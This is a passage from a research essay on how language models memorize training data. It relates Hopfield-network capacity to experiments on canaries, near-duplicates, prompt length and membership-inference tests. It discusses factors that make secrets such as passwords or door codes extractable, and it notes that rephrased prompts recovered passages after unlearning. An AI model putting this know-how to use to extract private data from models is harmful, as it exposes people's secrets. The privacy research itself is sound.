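In the reverse experiment, Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing sets of email addresses, each containing all the addresses in the smaller sets. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding new addresses increased the number of old ones they could extract when sampling from the models, by up to about 7.5 times. Part of this increase may occur because a model trained on more addresses probably writes addresses more often, which gives each stored address more chances to appear.

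Another experiment by Borkar and colleagues shows that particular texts can help make a stored sequence extractable. They found 177 cases in which an address was not extractable soon after the model saw it but became extractable later in the same training run. When they repeated the relevant stretch of training without the text that contained names from those addresses, all but ten of the addresses failed to appear. The later text had supplied pieces of the addresses, which would not happen with a random code because it does not share pieces with other text.

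The experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid both complications because they rank random codes after a fixed prompt. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding other canaries with 8 and 16 copies raised the median exposure of codes with one copy from 4.11 to 6.99. The median for codes with two copies rose from 9.97 to the maximum of 14.29.

The effect was even larger for Qwen3-14B on financial questions. When all 32 codes had four copies, their median exposure was 1.07, close to chance. When the other codes in the run had 16, 64 or 256 copies, codes with four copies reached the maximum of 13.29. If each training example counts as one stored item, these extra copies raise the sum of squared counts about elevenfold. That should more than triple the critical count and make the codes with four copies harder to retrieve.

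There are at least three possible explanations. The added canaries might teach the model the format of the records, they might give it practice at memorizing codes, or the larger total number of canary examples might itself have an effect. To separate these, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on emails containing 64 codes, each of which appeared eight times, with the last copy about 95% of the way through training. They then added a second group of 64 codes, also with eight copies each, whose last copies came either shortly before or shortly after those of the first group.

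Training on the second group before the first, instead of after it, raised the exposure of 86% of the codes in the first group, with a median increase of 4.77. Both orders used the same total number of canary examples, so the total cannot explain the difference. Without the second group, the first group's median exposure was between the medians for the two orders. This suggests that earlier canaries help the model memorize the first group and later ones interfere, although the experiment does not isolate either effect.

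A further test, run only once, kept the 512 additional training examples but changed how often each code occurred.

| Additional canary examples | Median exposure of the first group |
|---|---|
| None | 1.91 |
| 512 codes, one copy each | 1.16 |
| 64 codes, eight copies each | 7.21 |

Format alone is an unlikely explanation, because the codes with one copy each showed the model the same format just as many times and did not help. The interference formula also predicts the wrong order, since 64 codes with eight copies each contribute 4,096 to the sum of squares and 512 single codes contribute 512.

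Practice is the explanation that best fits these results. Storing a code gives the model little benefit if that code never appears again, but when codes repeat, training rewards the model for linking each sender to its code. Such practice improved the keys in the random-string experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. But repeating the same names and templates could also have helped in some other way, and one run is weak evidence.

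Eichin and colleagues found a possible sign that memorized sequences share mechanisms in ordinary pretraining. In the Pythia models, the updates from different frequently repeated sequences that the models had memorized aligned with one another, at first mainly in the lower attention layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, disabling one attention head in the first layer left only 6 of 64 memorized sequences extractable and raised the loss on other text by about 0.25. They did not find such a head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

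If practice is the main cause, a password in a database of similar, repeatedly used records is at greater risk than the same password on an isolated web page. The extra records would help the model store the password even though they contain no information about it.

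## Is a passage stored as a single pattern? Near-duplicates and partial cues

The capacity formulas count separate random patterns, each with a cue that identifies it. Real passages are often near-duplicates of one another, and someone trying to recover a passage may know only part of the text before it. Both facts affect what counts as a copy and how much we can infer from a failed extraction.

### How similar patterns merge

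Random patterns interfere through chance overlaps, which partly cancel. The overlaps between similar patterns all point the same way, so their interference adds up.

Suppose a Hopfield network stores three versions of one original pattern, each differing from the original at a random 10% of neurons. Any two versions agree at 82% of neurons, so their overlap is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. If the network starts in the first version, consider a neuron where only that version differs from the original. The first version contributes 1 in favor of the neuron's current value, while the other two contribute 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 in favor of the original value. The neuron therefore flips, and the network settles into the majority vote of the three versions. With only two versions, the contributions would be 1 and 0.64, so both versions would remain stable.

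If the three versions were form letters that differed only in a name and a door code, the network would keep the shared wording and lose the individual codes.

Kropff and Treves (2007), in *Uninformative memories will prevail*, analyzed how correlated patterns interfere with each other in networks where only a small fraction of neurons is active in each pattern. The standard storage rule subtracts the average fraction from every neuron's activity, so the contributions of random patterns cancel on average. Correlated patterns use some neurons much more often than others, and for those neurons the subtraction is too small. The leftover interference grows in proportion to the number of patterns instead of its square root. In simulations with correlated patterns, the number of retrievable patterns fell toward zero as the network became very large. Subtracting the share of patterns in which each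 neuron is active, instead of the network-wide average, restored the usual capacity.

Even with this correction, some patterns are more fragile than others. A neuron with popularity x adds noise in proportion to x(1 − x), so a pattern built from neurons that 20% of patterns use needs roughly 16 times as many connections per neuron as one built from neurons that 1% use. When Kropff and Treves removed connections at random, the patterns with the noisiest neurons disappeared first.

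*Full solution for the storage of correlated memories in an autoassociative memory* (Kropff, 2007) applied the corrected rule to 541 everyday concepts, which volunteers had described using 2,526 features. Retrieval was poor because a few features belonged to many concepts. Adding five neurons per concept, each active only for that concept, let the network retrieve all 541. Tirumala and colleagues saw a similar but smaller benefit when they put a unique number in front of every training passage.

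Newspaper sentences were easier to store than this theory might suggest. In a 1996 experiment described in *Storage of Natural Language Sentences in a Hopfield Network*, Collier gave each content word its own neuron and stored up to 1,412 sentences from newspaper editorials. Errors in recalling undamaged sentences first appeared at a load of about 0.20 patterns per neuron, compared with the limit of 0.14 for random patterns. Recall then worsened gradually and had not collapsed at a load of 0.34.

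Collier suggests that correlations between sentences helped raise the limit. But a typical sentence activated only about ten neurons out of hundreds or thousands, and Amit and colleagues had already found a limit of 0.18 for random patterns with unequal numbers of active and inactive neurons. The networks also stored which words occurred in a sentence but not their order, so they could not have reproduced a sentence word for word.

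### What an altered copy is worth

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much altered copies add to memorization. They inserted 100-token canaries into a collection of books and continued training four models on it. Each canary appeared once in its exact form and nine times with changes. They then calculated how many exact copies would have made the canary equally easy to detect by membership inference. The first two rows of the table cover all four models, and the rest cover GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

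| Change to the copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the data | 0.48 |
| One random token inserted between all tokens | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

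If a token counted only when it and the three tokens before it were intact, replacing 10 tokens would leave about 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the copy's value, which is close to the measured result. But replacing 50 tokens would leave only 0.5⁴, or 6%, well below the measured value. The models can evidently use a cue with gaps, as the results for inserted tokens also show. Shilov and colleagues suspect that attention learns to skip the irrelevant tokens, but they did not test this.

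Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. A copy was worth 0.65 when the ten replacement tokens fitted the context, compared with 0.54 when they were random. Paraphrases were worth more if they kept more of the original's four-token runs. A copy with 15 random replacements was worth more than any paraphrase, even though the replacements often made the text meaningless.

These results fit the majority vote in a Hopfield network fairly well. The replacements fell at different positions in each copy, so most copies agreed with the original at most positions. In a set of form letters, by contrast, the positions that vary are the ones that hold the secrets. The membership test averages over all 100 tokens, so losing a four-digit code would barely change its result. In the email experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, however, models trained on enough copies recovered every code from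 records that shared a format, presumably because the sender's name gave each record a distinct key.

### Near-copies and repetition counts

Altered copies also complicate the repetition counts in extraction studies. Shilov and colleagues looked for them in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection whose developers had already removed nearly identical documents. They chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched 5% of the collection. From this they estimated that each sequence had, on average, about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits. One source was a series of templated Wikipedia articles on French communes.

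If the values measured with ten copies also hold for thousands, the near-copies within 14 edits add the equivalent of 2,400 to 4,000 exact copies, and the more distant ones add another 4,000 to 8,000. The effective repetition count would then be roughly 7 to 13 times the exact count. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits.

The GPT-Neo extraction curve relied on repeats in the Pile, the models' public training collection. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile have at least one near-copy with no more than four replaced tokens, and 10% have as many such near-copies as exact copies. Sequences with the same number of exact copies can therefore have quite different effective counts. This could explain part, but probably not most, of the 450-fold range of critical counts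 that the curve would require if each passage had a sharp threshold.

### One trace or many associations?

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) investigated how a model produces a memorized passage. They continued training Pythia checkpoints on the original data, inserting new 256-token web passages at chosen intervals. They trained a control model the same way without the insertions. They also inserted versions of the passages with the tokens shuffled.

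One presentation had little effect. With batches of 128 examples, the model with 6.9 billion parameters could then reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, and larger batches weakened the memory of ordinary passages. Passwords are more like the shuffled text, so the 5-token figure is more relevant to them, even though many passwords would fit within 12 tokens. Both figures come from the best of many prompts, so they include some tokens that the model could have guessed.

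Huang and colleagues inserted passages at three stages of training to test whether better models memorize more. Later checkpoints reproduced longer stretches after the same number of presentations. Ordinary text was usually easier to memorize than shuffled text, which suggests that knowledge of English helps. But later checkpoints also memorized more of the shuffled text, where that knowledge helps little. Practice at storing arbitrary strings, as in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, could explain this part of the improvement.

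The researchers then tested whether the prefix creates a single internal state containing the whole passage. While a model was reciting, they replaced its internal vector for one prefix token with a vector from unrelated text and checked whether the next token changed. If one state held the passage, every later token should depend on it. Many did not, and the dependence weakened as the recitation went on. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the opening one rather than on the original prefix.

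In another test, they copied internal vectors from a model that had memorized a passage into the control model, which had never seen it. Copying the final layer's vectors made the control model produce the next memorized token in 85% of cases, but copying vectors from any one layer almost never made it produce the next four. In most layers, more than half of the successes did not require the memorizing model's own weights for that layer, because the control model's attention or feed-forward weights gave the same token from the copied input. In a few of the lower layers the share was only about 30%, so those layers probably hold more of what is specific to the passage.

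Huang and colleagues conclude that a model partly reconstructs a memorized passage using its general language ability. A control model could already predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens.

However, a chain of next-token associations would behave in much the same way. The cue for each token includes the tokens already written, so after a few steps the recent text can identify the next token with little help from the original prefix. Copying the vectors for one step into the control model supplies the value for that step, but the control model still lacks the associations for later steps. The experiments are therefore evidence against a single trace of the whole passage, but they are consistent with an associative memory that stores the passage as a series of next-token associations.

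The success of the control model's weights is harder to explain if every link belongs to one passage alone than if many links are shared with ordinary English and only the surprising tokens need new ones. Sharing helps less with a random code. A model may use general mechanisms to compute the key from "Maria" and "door code", but no other text contains the link from that key to the correct digits.

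If several cues lead into the same chain, blocking one should leave others working. Huang and colleagues tested methods for making GPT-Neo forget memorized passages of 50 tokens. After two of the methods, the original prompts still recovered 22% of the passages in full. Prompts that started at a different point or replaced a word with a similar one raised this to 56%.

### Partial cues and longer prefixes

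A Hopfield network can complete a pattern from a damaged copy if the copy lies in the pattern's basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the network settles into that pattern. The basins shrink as the network stores more patterns. Kropff and Treves note that at the critical load, the stored states are still stable but the network no longer moves toward them, so retrieval works only if the cue is the complete state. So a memory that fails to complete a partial cue may still hold the pattern.

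Recall in language models also depends on the cue, although the models extend a prefix instead of repairing a damaged pattern. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model with 50-token prefixes, and 65% with 450-token prefixes. The share rose by about 10 percentage points each time the prefix length doubled. They call this the discoverability phenomenon because some memorized text appears only when the prompt is long enough.

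In associative memory terms, a longer prefix can give a more distinctive key. But part of the increase could come from the choice of sequences. Sequences with long prefixes had to repeat over their full length of 500 tokens, and they may be easier to memorize than text that repeats for only 100 tokens. The percentages are also far above the rates for typical training text, because the sample favored repeated sequences.

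Real prompts often contain other text before the prefix, such as instructions or retrieved documents. Satvaty and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 50,000 passages, adding a related document, an unrelated document or no document before the prefix. In at least one of these conditions, 318 passages passed the cutoff with a 32-token prefix, and 858 did with a 128-token prefix. The added document had less effect on these passages when the prefix was longer: replacing the unrelated document with the related one typically lowered the probability of the memorized continuation by about 70% with the short prefix, but by only 4% with the long one.

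A related document might interfere with retrieval of the memorized text much as a similar key does in an associative memory, and a long prefix would then outweigh that interference. Added text did not reliably prevent extraction. Most of the extractable passages could be extracted in all three conditions, and a few only after the researchers added a document.

Someone looking for Maria's door code is unlikely to know the 450 tokens that came before it in the training data. Developers have that text, so they can find memorized secrets that an outsider would miss. Limiting prompt length would make such secrets harder to extract, as Carlini and colleagues suggest, but would not remove them from the model.

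### Measuring memory when recall fails

Cooper and colleagues test for memorization by comparing training texts with similar texts that the model has never seen. The test applies whether or not the model reproduces a text.

They use the same kind of prompt for every text and record the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation. For each training text, they then compute

p = (1 + number of unseen texts with at least as high a probability) / (1 + number of unseen texts)

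If the model had retained nothing from the training text, the text should rank like an unseen one, so p would be 0.01 or lower at most 1% of the time. The researchers choose an acceptable false-positive rate in advance and count a text as memorized only if p is no higher than that rate.

One study tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given 50 tokens, greedy decoding produced the next 10 for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, calculated from the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only unseen passage the model completed contained text from before the cutoff.

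The 10-token continuations produced more matches than the 50-token ones, but less evidence of memorization. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the model had detectably memorized 1.06% of the 10-token continuations and 2.64% of the 50-token ones.

Searching for a prompt that produces a particular text can be misleading too. Cooper and colleagues used an earlier method of this kind to get Llama 2 13B to output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method worked for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

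For whole books, they compared each book in the training data with a later one by the same author. For example, they matched *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping* and excluded the later book's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, which the model had probably seen elsewhere. The most probable 50-token passage in the rest of the later book set the threshold for the earlier one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four pairs of books ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, or an average probability of about 0.29 to 0.38 per token.

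By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorized text is practically impossible to obtain by sampling. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear with 95% certainty. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, sampling would recover an expected 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word.

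The evidence from books is weaker than the Wikipedia test in one respect, because each threshold depends on a single later book and so has no known false-positive rate. A famous older book also has many summaries and discussions online, which could make its wording easier to predict even if the model hadn't memorized it. Cooper and colleagues checked how much their result depended on passages close to the threshold by raising the threshold by a factor of 100,000. The memorized share of *The Da Vinci Code* fell from 68.5% to 55.6%, so most of the memorized passages were well above the original threshold.

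Researchers choose a canary's secret at random, so every other candidate can serve as a control and they don't have to search for comparable unseen text. The value of p is then the secret's rank divided by the number of candidates, and exposure is −log₂(p). An exposure of 10 gives a p of about 0.001, which is strong evidence that the model memorized the secret, even if no prompt makes the model output it. The median exposure of 4.1 for screenshot codes with one copy is weak evidence for any single code, but a median this high across many codes would be very unlikely if the model had memorized none of them.
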